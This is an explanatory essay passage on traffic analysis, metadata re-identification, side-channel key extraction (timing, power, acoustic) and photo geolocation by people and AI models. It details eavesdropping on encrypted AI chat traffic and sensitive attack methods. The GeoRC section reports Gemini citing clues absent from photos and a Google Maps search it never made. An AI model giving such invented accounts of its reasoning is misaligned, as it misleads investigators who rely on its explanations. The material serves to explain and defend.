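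| Call signs | P7J to SF9 and 5KQ | The sender and the receivers |
| Times of origin and interception | 10:30 and 11:10 | How long the message waited |
| Length | 114 letters | How much the sender had to say |
| Part | 2 of 4 | Which messages belong together |
| Discriminant | QXT | Which key the sender used |
| Indicator setting | VIN | Where the rotors stood when the sender enciphered the message key |

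Each key had four discriminants, and an operator could use any of them, with its letters in any order. To separate traffic by key, Welchman had to sort the day's discriminants into sets of four. He realised that all parts of a long message went to the same recipients and must therefore share a key. Operators nearly always changed the discriminant from one part to the next, so one four-part message usually revealed a complete set. The analysts at the army's intercept station in Chatham had the same headers but sometimes grouped them wrongly, because they didn't fully understand what discriminants were for.

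Welchman plotted each message on a chart by frequency and time, then underlined it in red, blue or green according to its key. The colours became the names of the keys, including the Red key that Hut 6 later broke every day. Different parts of the German forces had different keys, so each colour stood for a separate group of units. The headers alone didn't show which group, but Welchman learned from French reports that Green was the German army's administrative network. He also found that its call signs repeated from month to month, so he could give Chatham a daily forecast of which ones to listen for.

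### From radio networks to an order of battle

An order of battle lists an enemy's units, where they are and who commands whom. To build one from radio traffic, analysts began by working out which stations belonged together. Stations in a network shared a frequency, but transmitters drifted and neighbouring networks were easy to confuse. Analysts then looked at who answered whom. In a "star", one control station communicated with two or more outstations. This was the most common arrangement because it most closely matched the chain of command, according to siginthistorian's *Records and Memory* (2025), a blog post by a former historian of GCHQ, Bletchley Park's successor.

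In direction-finding, two or more receiving stations measured the direction a signal came from, and the transmitter was where the lines crossed. At 500 kilometres, a one-degree error moves the line by about 9 kilometres, so the method could find the district a headquarters was in more easily than the village.

Call signs changed every day, so analysts had to recognise the same stations under new names. Arthur Bonsall, who worked on German air force signals at Bletchley, describes two ways of doing this in *Bletchley Park and the RAF Y Service*. In "fingerprinting", skilled listeners recognised individual German operators by the way they tapped the Morse key. In "footprinting", analysts told bomber groups apart by small differences in procedure, since each group's signals officer applied the standard instructions in his own way. The RAF's station at Cheadle combined these methods with direction-finding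 to identify bomber formations and their bases.

Other signals gave warning of what a unit was about to do. German bombers tested their radios before each operation, so the tuning signals showed that a raid was coming. Before the war, listeners had estimated the size of training exercises by counting the aircraft call signs. Fighter Command didn't always use such information well. Early in the war Cheadle, which had orders to pass on its reports without explanation, reported that bombers were heading for the Forth Bridge. Fighter Command ignored the report, and the attack came as a surprise.

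Analysts needed another source to attach names to the stations. In 1940 and 1941, a group at Bletchley matched unit names from decrypted Enigma messages to call signs and frequencies, according to an American officer's account on Codes and Ciphers. A match could remain useful even when the codebreakers could not read the messages. Until the German army began enciphering its call signs in November 1944, analysts could identify some units by their frequencies alone.

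The Oxford Dictionary of National Biography's *Welchman, (William) Gordon* (2004) calls the development of traffic analysis Welchman's greatest contribution, but the American officer wrote that nobody at Bletchley did any in the very early days of the war. The term probably means different things in the two accounts. Welchman sorted messages so that listeners and codebreakers knew which ones to work on. The detailed study of networks that produced an order of battle came later and was largely the work of others.

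### Silence before the Ardennes

The Germans knew how much radio traffic could reveal. Their air force's signals intelligence service grew from 21 people in 1937 to 13,000 in 1945, according to the US Department of Defense's *Volume 5 German AF Sigint Service*. An army can protect itself by transmitting less, as the Germans did before their surprise attack in the Ardennes on 16 December 1944.

siginthistorian quotes a history that Bletchley's traffic analysts wrote in the summer of 1945. On 13 October the Germans had ordered radio silence across one army group's area while a panzer army moved elsewhere. They ordered another silence on 9 November, when a forward network sent only one message, and that network stayed quiet until the attack. The analysts knew from such cases that a day's silence could mean that a formation was moving.

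The silence could also have had an innocent explanation, because as the Germans retreated towards their own border, they could use telephone lines instead of radio. If an army falling back on its telephone network is about as likely to go quiet as one preparing to attack, the likelihood ratio is close to one, and the silence should barely change an analyst's opinion. The silence also left the codebreakers with less material. They broke Bantam, the main Enigma key in the west, only three times in November, and the army messages they read contained no sign of the offensive.

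The stations still transmitting offered better evidence. From mid-November, several networks of Army Group B came back on the air, and a new one for the Sixth Panzer Army appeared on 28 November. The analysts concluded afterwards that the Germans had been testing their links for the offensive.

Neil Webster, who helped write the 1945 history, recalled 40 years later that he had read a message setting up a new star for the armoured divisions and ordering them to keep silent except for brief calls. He thought this looked like preparation for a counter-offensive, but his unit decided not to report it, partly because they would look silly if they were wrong. Webster believed this decision cost lives, but he was writing without access to the records, and siginthistorian doubts his view. Bletchley's customers did not particularly welcome its interpretations, and the Allied commands were responsible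 for combining all the evidence.

### What telephone records reveal

Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell studied how much telephone records reveal about a person. More than 800 volunteers installed an app that collected the numbers, times and lengths of their calls and texts, according to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016). This gave the researchers records of over 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts.

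One participant had called a cardiologist, a local drugstore and a hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. The researchers inferred that this person probably had a heart condition. Another had often called a rifle manufacturer's support line and a gun dealer that prominently advertised semiautomatic rifles, and so probably owned such a rifle. Each call has many possible explanations, but few of them explain all of a person's calls. The first caller might still have been helping a sick relative. Both inferences also depended on knowing who owned each number, which the call records didn't contain.

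Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016) reports that the researchers concluded telephone records also readily reveal people's locations and relationships. They had some Facebook data for checking their inferences, but called their dataset "small and unrepresentative" in a passage quoted by Boing Boing (2016). The health and gun examples, which came from a small selection of participants, show that such inferences are possible, but not how often they would be correct.

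At the time, the US National Security Agency could examine the records of anyone within two calls of a suspect. The researchers estimated that this could include about 25,000 people per suspect, which is what one would expect if everyone had about 160 contacts and none overlapped.

### Singling out and naming

In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied 15 months of mobile-phone location records for 1.5 million people. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out about 95% of them, meaning nobody else's record contained all four.

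Picking one person out of 1.5 million takes 20.5 bits of information, or about 5.1 bits from each of four points, where a point is a place and time. A point supplies that much if only one person in 35 was in the same area at the same time. Most places hold a far smaller share of the population than that, so four points can still be enough when they belong to the same daily routine and some of their information overlaps.

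Including more people in a location dataset does little to protect them from re-identification. A 2021 study, *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, used records accurate to about a square kilometre and an hour. Its lowest estimate of the risk was 22%, above the 5% maximum that the United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts.

A unique record is still anonymous until somebody connects it to a name, which requires a second source. Welchman could tell that Green was a separate network, but he needed the French reports to learn whose it was. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* overlooks the difference between a unique record and an identified one when it says that de Montjoye and colleagues identified users with 95% accuracy. It also cites a study by Zang and colleagues that did involve a second source, in which an attacker who knew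 people's home and work addresses could identify up to 35% of them from the two phone masts each person used most.

Photographs can also supply the name missing from a record. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes how paparazzi pictures made it possible to trace celebrities in taxi records released by New York. The pictures often showed a cab's identification number, so anyone who recognised the passenger could look up the trip.

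### What encrypted internet traffic gives away

Encryption hides a message's content but usually not its length. With TLS, the standard protection for web traffic, the ciphertext is generally longer than the plaintext by a fixed amount. AI chat services send an answer in pieces, called tokens, while the model is still generating it. Each token is a word or part of a word, and if each is sent separately, an eavesdropper can work out its length. "I am not a doctor" might appear as 1, 3, 4, 2 and 7 characters, counting each space as part of the word after it.

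Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to turn such sequences of lengths into plausible sentences. They reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Many sentences share the same sequence of lengths, so the attack also relied on what the model had learned about how assistants usually write.

In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tried only to recognise a conversation's topic. With a language model's help, they wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and put each version to 28 AI models 100 times. They mixed these conversations with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained programs to recognise the topic from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets, and tested them on wordings not used in training.

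The measure of success combines the share of target conversations found with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect attack scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50%. The best attack scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models and 71% on the most resistant one. Packet sizes were usually more informative than timing. On Mistral Large, one program scored 100% using sizes alone and 64% using timing alone.

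A sensitive topic would be much rarer in real traffic. McDonald and Bar Or projected what would happen if only about one conversation in 10,000 was on the target topic. They reported that, for 17 models, an attacker could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

That projection goes well beyond the data. The published figures are consistent with a test on about 2,340 unrelated conversations, where one false alarm is a rate of more than four in 10,000. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the projected share of correct alarms falls from 100% to 10.5% if the attacker tries to find half of the targets instead of a fifth. A single false alarm would cause that drop. Even if a program raises no false alarms in 2,340 conversations, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as one in 780, and more than 98% of its alarms would then be wrong.

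McDonald and Bar Or advise reading their results cautiously, but they also say a real attacker might do better, because their programs improved with more training data and an attacker could watch the same person over several conversations. However, all their target prompts were versions of one question, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would recognise a broader subject.

The internet company Cloudflare responded to Weiss and colleagues' attack by adding text of random length to each token, and OpenAI and Microsoft did something similar after learning about Whisper Leak. In a test on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, this padding reduced Whisper Leak's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think that is probably enough to make current attacks impractical.

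They also tested two other defences. Sending tokens in batches of at least five removed most of the risk for most models tested, though the score for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Adding dummy packets lowered the scores by varying amounts and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tests what else an eavesdropper could infer. It uses recordings of 60,000 exchanges with ten AI models, based on 60 prompts of six types. It also covers teams of two to five AI agents working on ten types of task, such as fixing software bugs or analysing contracts.

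| What the eavesdropper infers | Number of options | Accuracy by guessing | Accuracy from traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which AI model is answering | 10 | 10% | 97.7% |
| Type of prompt | 6 | 17% | 76.7% |
| Type of task a team of agents is doing | 10 | 10% | up to 90.7% |

The eavesdropper in these tests already had the list of possible answers and labelled examples of each. The researchers also ran the models on their own server, so the results don't show how well the padding on commercial services works. The eavesdropper could still detect the task from the traffic of just one agent in a team.

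*Detecting Shadow AI* considers whether companies could use such methods to find AI agents that their staff run without permission. A company would have to train a separate detector for each agent and provider, and the result would be only a probability. The company also couldn't tell from the traffic patterns which employee was running the agent.

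## How do machines give away secrets through timing, power and sound?

A machine that encrypts messages takes time, draws current, emits radio waves and makes noise, and any of these can depend on the secret it is handling. Engineers call such an effect a side channel. Like the sizes of encrypted packets, it can reveal something about a message even if no one breaks the cipher.

During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy protected their teleprinter messages with one-time tapes, a form of the one-time pad, which codebreakers cannot break however much ciphertext they collect. The NSA's *TEMPEST*, written by Jeffrey Friedman in 1972, describes how, in 1943, a researcher at Bell Laboratories was testing the machine that combined the tape with the message. An oscilloscope some distance away in the same laboratory showed a spike at every step of the machine, and the researcher found that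 the spikes revealed the plaintext. Crypto Museum attributes the leak to the five relays representing each character's five symbols, which did not operate at exactly the same moment.

The army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit this outside a laboratory, so Bell's engineers set up in a New York building about 80 feet across the street from an army cipher centre and recorded its signals for about an hour. Within another three or four hours, they had recovered about three quarters of the plaintext. It helped that they knew the machine, which Bell had supplied.

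Sound can also reveal a key. During the Suez crisis of 1956, Britain's security service, MI5, modified a telephone in the Egyptian embassy in London to pick up the sound of a clerk entering the day's settings into a cipher machine, according to Ross Anderson's *Side Channels* (2020). Crypto Museum's *Peter Wright* identifies the machine as a Hagelin, whose key included the positions of several wheels. If a wheel has 26 positions, hearing where the clerk set it gives 4.7 bits of the key, which cuts the remaining search by a factor of 26. In 1960 MI5's scientists noticed that the enciphered signal from the French embassy carried a faint trace of the plaintext, and the British read the embassy's traffic for the next three years.

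### Timing a secret calculation

RSA, a widely used encryption system, deciphers a message by raising a number y to a secret power, dividing by a public number n and keeping the remainder. Suppose the secret power is 13, or 1101 in binary. A simple program starts with 1 and works through the bits from left to right. It multiplies by y if the bit is 1, skips the multiplication if the bit is 0, and then squares the result before moving to the next bit.

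| Bit | Multiply by y? | Result | After squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | y | y² |
| 1 | Yes | y³ | y⁶ |
| 0 | No | y⁶ | y¹² |
| 1 | Yes | y¹³ | (finished) |

Each 1 requires an extra multiplication, so the total time shows that three of the four bits are 1. That narrows 16 possible keys to four. For a 256-bit key, however, the number of 1s gives only about 5 bits of information.

Kocher, in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996), showed how to find the rest. Some numbers take slightly longer to multiply than others. Suppose the attacker has already found the first two bits, 11, and has timed the computer on many known values of y. The program has reached y⁶, and it will multiply this by y only if the third bit is 1. The attacker can calculate which values of y would make that multiplication slow. If the computer takes longer on those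 values, the third bit is probably 1; otherwise it is probably 0. The attacker then uses the same timings to find the fourth bit.

The attacker subtracts the predicted time of each step from the measured totals. A correct prediction removes some of the variation between messages, while a wrong one adds to it. A wrong guess also spoils every later prediction, so the attacker soon notices the mistake and can go back to correct it.

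Kocher tested the idea on a 120-megahertz Pentium. A calculation with a 256-bit secret took about 420 milliseconds, with a typical variation of 0.235 milliseconds, or 0.06%. With 250 timings, a comparison of the right guess for a step with a wrong one was correct 88% of the time. The number of timings needed grows only in proportion to the length of the key, whereas the number of possible keys doubles with each added bit.

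The attacker needs accurate timings and knowledge of the target's design, although Kocher thought an attacker could probably infer the design from the timings. Anderson reports that David Brumley and Dan Boneh carried out the attack remotely in 2003, extracting a web server's private key by timing about a million decryptions.

### Averaging away the noise

The current that a chip draws depends slightly on the data it is processing. In *Differential Power Analysis* (1999), Kocher, Jaffe and Jun used this dependence to find keys even when the effect was much smaller than the noise. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the method on a smart card running AES, the standard modern cipher, with a 128-bit key.

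AES begins by combining each of the 16 bytes of a plaintext block with one byte of the key and looking up the result in a public table. The output of one lookup therefore depends on a single byte of the key, which has 256 possible values. The attacker records the card's power use while it enciphers thousands of known plaintexts, then tests each value as follows:

1. Assume that the key byte has this value, and calculate one bit of the table's output for every plaintext.
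2. Sort the power recordings, called traces, into two groups according to whether that bit should be 0 or 1.
3. Average each group and subtract one average from the other.

If the guess is right, the groups differ in that bit, and a spike appears when the card handles it. A wrong guess sorts the traces roughly at random, so the averages are nearly the same.

In the example, the measured power averaged 116.9 units when the bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0. Individual measurements varied by about 10.7 units, so a guess based on one measurement would be right only about 60% of the time.

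Averaging helps because random errors partly cancel. If each trace has an independent error of typical size σ, the variances add, so the sum of m errors has a typical size of σ√m, and their average has a typical size of σ/√m. The attacker splits m traces into two equal halves and compares their averages, so the typical error in the difference is 2σ/√m. The real difference stays at 5 units however many traces there are.

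| Traces | Typical error in the difference | Real difference divided by typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 400 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| 4,000 | 0.34 | 15 |

With 100 traces, about five of the 255 wrong guesses would produce a difference of 5 units by chance. With 400, the chance that any of them would is below one in 1,000. An attacker who doesn't know when the lookup happens must search thousands of moments in each trace, which makes it much more likely that a wrong guess will produce such a difference somewhere. The 4,000 traces in the example are more than enough to compensate for this.

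The attacker can reuse the same traces for all 16 bytes, so finding the whole key takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 tests instead of a search through 3 × 10³⁸ keys. Shannon had advised designers to prevent attackers from solving a cipher piece by piece. AES mixes the bytes together to prevent this, but it does so in stages, and the power traces expose an early stage when the bytes are still separate.

In one of the 1999 measurements, a single bit changed the current by about 40 millionths of an ampere, several times smaller than the ordinary variation at that moment. Kocher and colleagues had extracted keys from almost 50 products. They needed little or no information about how a product implemented its cipher, because the spikes showed where to look, but they did need the cipher's published design and a record of its inputs or outputs. According to Anderson, all the smart cards then on the market appeared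 vulnerable, and the discovery delayed their use in banking by two or three years.

These attacks use a large amount of data to recover a short key. One power recording in the 2011 paper contains nearly 40 million measurements taken while a chip enciphered a megabyte of data. Computer screens also supply repeated data, because they redraw the same picture many times a second. Anderson reproduces an image that Markus Kuhn recovered from a laptop's radio emissions several rooms away, through three plasterboard walls. Kuhn averaged 12 frames, which took 160 milliseconds and would reduce random noise by a factor of about 3.5.

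### A laptop's hum and a bag of crisps

In *RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis*, Genkin, Shamir and Tromer (2014) recovered a full 4,096-bit RSA key from the sound of a laptop within an hour, using either a mobile phone next to the computer or a sensitive microphone 10 metres away. They succeeded even though a two-gigahertz processor goes through 100,000 cycles during one vibration of a 20-kilohertz sound, the highest pitch that ordinary microphones pick up.

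The microphone could not follow individual operations, so the attackers sent the laptop ciphertexts designed to make GnuPG, a popular encryption program, repeat similar operations many times while deciphering them. The resulting sound lasted long enough to pick up, and it depended on a secret bit. The attack required detailed knowledge of the software and a computer that would decipher messages from the attacker. The attackers chose what the target would process, as in the wartime minelaying that prompted German warnings.

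Silent video can also reveal sound. In 2014 Abe Davis and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere recovered intelligible speech by filming a crisp packet through soundproof glass from about 4.5 metres away. The voice made the packet vibrate by a tiny fraction of a pixel, too little for any single pixel to show clearly, so the researchers combined measurements from across the image. Their high-speed cameras took 2,000 to 6,000 frames per second. A camera needs at least two frames per vibration, so 2,000 frames per second can capture sounds up to 1,000 hertz. They also recovered some sound with an ordinary camera at 60 frames per second, because its sensor read the rows of each frame at slightly different times.

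### Practising on a similar device

An attacker can reduce the number of measurements needed from a target by studying a similar device first. In a template attack, the attacker records how an identical chip's power use varies with known data, then looks for the same patterns in the target. Kocher and colleagues reported that an automated version could find keys for DES, an older standard cipher, with fewer than 15 traces from most smart cards. The attacker still collects plenty of data, but most of it comes from the practice device before the attack begins.

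The templates Anderson describes assume the measurements follow a particular statistical distribution, whereas a neural network can learn more complicated patterns from labelled examples. It can also learn what the hidden signal usually looks like and use that to repair a poor recording.

In 2025 researchers at the University of California, Irvine, used this method to recover speech from a computer mouse, in an attack called Mic-E-Mouse. Voices make a desk vibrate slightly, and the optical sensors in high-performance mice can detect the movement. The raw signal was unevenly timed and missing many frequencies, so the researchers filtered it and passed it through a neural network trained on speech. Under controlled conditions, speech recognition was about 42% to 61% accurate on two standard collections of recordings. The attack also requires a program on the victim's computer that can read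 detailed mouse data. The network may fill in a missing sound with a plausible wrong one, so the reconstructed speech can be clear but inaccurate.

### Why the leaks are hard to stop

The most direct defence is to block the signal. After the New York test, Bell built a version of its machine with shielding and filters, but this enclosed the machine almost completely, which trapped heat and made the controls hard to reach. The Signal Corps rejected it and instead told commanders to control an area about 100 feet across. The problem was forgotten until 1951, when the CIA read plaintext from the same type of machine a quarter of a mile down its signal line. New rules required a controlled zone of 200 feet in every direction, or at least ten teleprinters running at once to confuse an eavesdropper. The NSA admits that 200 feet was the most that the majority of stations could manage.

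Partial fixes often left a signal that could be measured. Engineers modified teleprinters so that all the relays operated together and produced one spike per character instead of five, but the size of the spike still depended on the character. Soundproofing a room with acoustic tiles made it easier for a hidden microphone to pick up the machine's sound, because the tiles removed echoes.

According to Anderson, NATO governments spent billions of dollars a year on shielding and realised after the Cold War that usually nobody had been listening. They now rate equipment by how far away someone could exploit its signals, keep the most sensitive data far from the edge of the site, and add shielding only where necessary.

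Programmers can try to make every calculation take the same time, but Kocher warned that this is difficult because compilers and memory caches introduce unintended variations. It is also slow, since every operation must take as long as the slowest one. Performing the extra multiplication even for a 0 is not enough, because the time later steps take still depends on the numbers they process. A program that always takes the same time may still draw different amounts of power.

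Random delays are a weaker defence than they look, because the attacker can average them away. If an attacker needs 1,000 timings to break a system whose times vary by 10 milliseconds, adding a random delay that varies by one second raises that to 10 million, because the noise is 100 times larger and the number of timings needed grows with the square of the noise. That would stop most attackers, but cryptographers normally expect a much larger margin of safety.

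Masking prevents the attacker from predicting the calculation. The computer multiplies the message by a fresh random number before raising it to the secret power, then removes the effect afterwards. The attacker still knows the original message but no longer knows which numbers the computer is multiplying, and so cannot test guesses about individual bits in the usual way. Designers can mask ciphers such as AES in a similar way. Kocher and colleagues caution that an attacker can sometimes defeat such measures by combining measurements from several moments in the same trace.

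Another defence limits how many traces the attacker can collect for any one key. Modern bank cards derive a new key for each transaction by encrypting a counter with a master key stored on the card. An attacker who averages over many transactions therefore learns little about any single transaction key. However, the card still uses the master key every time it derives a new one, so that step needs its own protection.

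## How do people and AI systems work out where a photograph or a post comes from?

Geolocation means working out where a photograph was taken or where an author lives. A photograph can reveal where it was taken through details that nobody meant to include, much as a chip's power use can reveal its cryptographic key. Some image files contain coordinates as metadata. Without them, an analyst can still use the roads, plants, buildings and shadows in the picture, because each of these fits some places better than others.

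### Narrowing the map

In the game GeoGuessr, players see a random Google Street View scene and guess where it is. Georgia Tech (2026) describes how Radu Casapu, a student there who won the 2025 world championship, located a picture of a country road. The table converts each of his clues into bits, assuming that every square kilometre of land is equally likely and that each clue rules out everywhere that doesn't match it.

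| Clue | Area still possible | Size (km²) | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All land on Earth | 149 million | |
| White house with a red, hipped roof | Spain and Portugal | 598,000 | 8.0 |
| Trees resembling a eucalyptus forest | Galicia and northern Portugal | 51,000 | 3.6 |
| Flat, wide signposts | Galicia, in north-western Spain | 30,000 | 0.8 |

Only two regions were left, so the signposts, which are common in Spain but not in Portugal, settled the answer with less than one bit of information. Real clues rarely exclude a region completely. Eucalyptus, for example, also grows further south in Portugal, so the trees make the north more probable without ruling out the rest. Finding the exact square kilometre would take another 15 bits.

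Casapu starts with roads and electricity poles because they are often the same throughout a country, then uses vegetation, landscape and architecture to find the region. For *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) collected 800 written explanations from Casapu and two other expert players, who mentioned infrastructure more than any other kind of clue. Yellow and black stripes on the end of a bridge suggested Panama. Long dashes along the edge of a road suggested Norway, since Sweden uses short ones.

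Investigators find the exact spot within a region by comparing the picture with maps and satellite images. In July 2018 a video spread online of soldiers shooting two women and two young children. Cameroon's government dismissed it as fake, and people on social media placed it in north-west Cameroon or in Mali. Leroy and Strick investigated it for the BBC in *Cameroon atrocity*. The video showed a mountain ridge in the background, but Cameroon and Mali together cover about 1.7 million square kilometres. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, a source in Cameroon thought the ridge looked like one in the north of the country. Poynter reports that the team received a tip to look near the small town of Zelevet.

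If the tip covered anywhere within 20 kilometres of the town, it left about 1,300 square kilometres to search, a gain of more than 10 bits of information. The reporters then matched details in the video to satellite images. The video was good evidence for confirming a location because a skyline has many peaks and dips that all have to match, but local knowledge had already made the search much shorter.

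According to The Intercept (2018), the reporters also used shadows to date the killings to between 20 March and 5 April 2015. The length of a person's shadow gives the sun's height in the sky, and the shadow's direction gives the sun's bearing. At a known place, the sun reaches a given height and bearing on about two dates a year, one on either side of a solstice. Shadows cannot show the year, which has to come from other evidence, such as a building that is missing from earlier satellite images.

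Shadows can also show which way a camera was pointing. Citizen Evidence Lab's *How to Crack Complex Geolocation Challenges* (2021) describes an investigation of videos of a massacre near Mahibere Dego in Ethiopia. People's shadows were much longer than their height, so the sun was low, and the later videos showed dusk, so it was setting. The shadows therefore ran roughly from south-west to north-east. The investigators examined every escarpment in the area that fitted and found a likely spot. Citizen Evidence Lab still had doubts because Google Earth showed the terrain imprecisely, so it built its own 3D model of the area to check. Comparing a scene with 100 cliffs gives 100 chances of a near match, which adds almost 7 bits to the solver's freedom.

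In March 2017, the actor Shia LaBeouf broadcast live video of a flag at a secret location, and users of the website 4chan set out to find it with almost no evidence except the sky. TheBlaze (2017), citing Heat Street, reports that a sighting of LaBeouf at a diner in Greeneville, Tennessee, narrowed the search at once. The time of sunset in the video matched the town's. At that latitude, the sun sets about a minute later for every 22 kilometres further west, so timing a sunset to the minute narrows the location to a strip a few tens of kilometres wide, running roughly north to south. The strip through Greeneville also crosses Michigan, so the sunset could not rule out the Great Lakes, where some searchers thought the flag was. The searchers settled the question by comparing aircraft trails in the video with flight-tracking websites, which showed two planes crossing over Greeneville at the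 same time as they appeared in the video.

In the best-known version of the story, somebody then drove around the area honking a car horn until viewers heard it on the broadcast. Like the American message about Midway's water supply, the horn was a signal that the searchers created themselves to see where it would be picked up.

### AI systems against expert players

The investigative group Bellingcat reported in April 2025 that language models had improved dramatically at geolocation since 2023. Its founder, Eliot Higgins, compared the change to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one (quoted in Willison, 2025). The models speed up the same work, but a person still has to check the result.

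AI models' progress at locating photographs was uneven at first. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes how Bellingcat tested models in June 2025 on its staff's holiday photographs and repeated the test two months later with 20 of the photographs. OpenAI's new GPT-5 did considerably worse than its older o4-mini-high, which had won in June. One photograph showed a Ferris wheel behind the dunes at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. Most of the older models recognised the country but chose Scheveningen, a better-known resort with a Ferris wheel on its pier. GPT-5 Pro chose a beach in France, and only Google's AI Mode named the right town. Twenty photographs are too few to rank models that perform similarly, but they were enough to show that a newer model could do worse than an older one.

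Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) reports a much larger test. The company gave models 6,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, spread across the continents, without metadata, web search or other tools. All the models in the table are Anthropic's except Kimi K3, which anyone can download.

| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
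|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

The median error describes a typical photograph, while the last column depends on the easier ones. Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 had almost the same median error, but Kimi K3 placed many more photographs within a kilometre. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 kilometres and Opus 5's was 181. A circle with the smaller radius has about one twenty-fourth the area, so Mythos Preview's typical answer gave about 4.6 bits more information about the location.

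Anthropic attributes the improvement to better vision and more knowledge of the world. One photograph showed a pub called the Stag's Head in Cape Town. A more famous pub of that name in New Zealand misled Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, which eventually answered Melbourne and Wellington. The name fitted both pubs equally well, so other details in the picture had to outweigh the famous pub's higher prior probability. Mythos 5 used those details to identify Cape Town.

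To compare AI models with people, Anthropic used published results from 458 GeoGuessr matches. The median error was 151 kilometres for players in the top 0.01%, 174 kilometres for those in the next division, and 1,714 kilometres for those in a much weaker division. Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman ability on outdoor photographs.

The comparison is indirect because the people and the models saw different pictures. The players saw Street View scenes, which are always on a route the camera could travel, while the models saw Flickr photographs, which can show anything from a famous cathedral to an empty hillside. The players could also look around and move along the road, whereas the models had a single still image. Expert players learn to recognise Street View's cars and cameras, which would not help them with Flickr photographs. Anthropic's figures put the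 best models in the range of strong players, but because some of these differences favour the models and others favour the players, the figures don't establish which would do better on the same photographs.

Talreja and colleagues tested people and models on scenes from GeoGuessr, 500 in all, and counted how often each named the right country. Georgia Tech's summary gives 90% for the best model and 96% for the human team. The paper gives 97.3% for Casapu, 96.7% and 90.0% for the other two experts, and 91.2% for the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which beat one of the three experts. The experts' percentages correspond to the 150 scenes that all three studied, while the models answered all 500. The experts also sometimes used the game's compass, which the models didn't have.

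Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, used 42 locations from the finals of the 2023 and 2024 world championships. Models could turn, zoom and move through the scenes. Prior work suggests that the game awards

points = 5,000 × e^(−d/1,492)

for a guess that is d kilometres away. The best of 23 models, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, equivalent to an error of 207 kilometres. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770, equivalent to 70 kilometres. (These distances come from average scores, so they are not comparable with Anthropic's medians.)

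The players had only a minute per round, but they could mark their guesses on a map, while the models had to state coordinates from memory. Counting only the better of two guesses also favoured the players. Many of the weaker models scored badly because they never answered, and 46% of all the models' attempts at the championship rounds earned no points. In Mao and colleagues' tests, champions were ahead of Opus 4.8 on Street View, but the tests did not include Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 or Opus 5, and the strongest models of late 2026 may have closed the gap.

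The four most accurate models in that test moved about three times or fewer per location. When the researchers cut each view to its top or bottom half, Opus 4.8 kept 98% of its score. It seems to have needed only a few glimpses to recognise most places.

Results also depend on where the picture was taken. *From Pixels to Places* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten earlier models did best in regions such as North America and Western Europe. *Where on Earth?* (2025) reports scores up to 42.7% higher in some areas than in others. Anthropic balanced its photographs by continent, but a single median can hide such differences.

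### Evidence that is not in the picture

Talreja and colleagues were mainly interested in how models explain their answers. They compared each model's list of clues with an expert's list for the same picture. They scored agreement from 0 to 100, combining how many of the model's clues matched the expert's with how many of the expert's clues the model covered.

| Source of the explanation | Agreement with an expert | Correct country |
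|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 56.7 | 90–97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.7 | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 91.2% |
| Llama 3.2, a small open model | 24.0 | 58.4% |
| A model told the location but not shown the picture | 18.1 | |

Experts agreed only moderately with each other, because there are many ways to recognise a place and nobody lists every clue, so a low score doesn't prove that an explanation is false. But Llama's explanations matched the experts' only slightly better than those of a model that had never seen the picture. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about equally good explanations, although Gemini was far better at finding the right country.

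The researchers found that some explanations cited clues that were not in the pictures. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered Ukraine, but its explanation cited blurred Cyrillic letters on a bus stop that, according to the researchers, were not there. The explanation also cited a Google Maps search as confirmation, although the model had no access to Google Maps. In another case, the model treated a roadside post as proof that the road was in Germany, when it was in Czechia.

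James Hays, one of the study's authors, noticed that the invented details usually fitted the correct answer. If a model had first imagined Cyrillic letters and then reasoned from them, it should often have named the wrong country. Hays thinks the models recognise a place from many features at once and then look for supporting evidence, some of it real and some made up. The gap between accuracy and explanation in the table fits this view. People may do something similar, since Talreja and colleagues suggest studying how much of the experts' knowledge is tacit.

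So a model's list of clues should not count as extra evidence for its answer. An investigator can check each clue against the picture and compare the proposed spot with satellite images as the BBC's reporters did. Talreja and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, so newer ones may invent fewer clues.

### What a week of posts reveals

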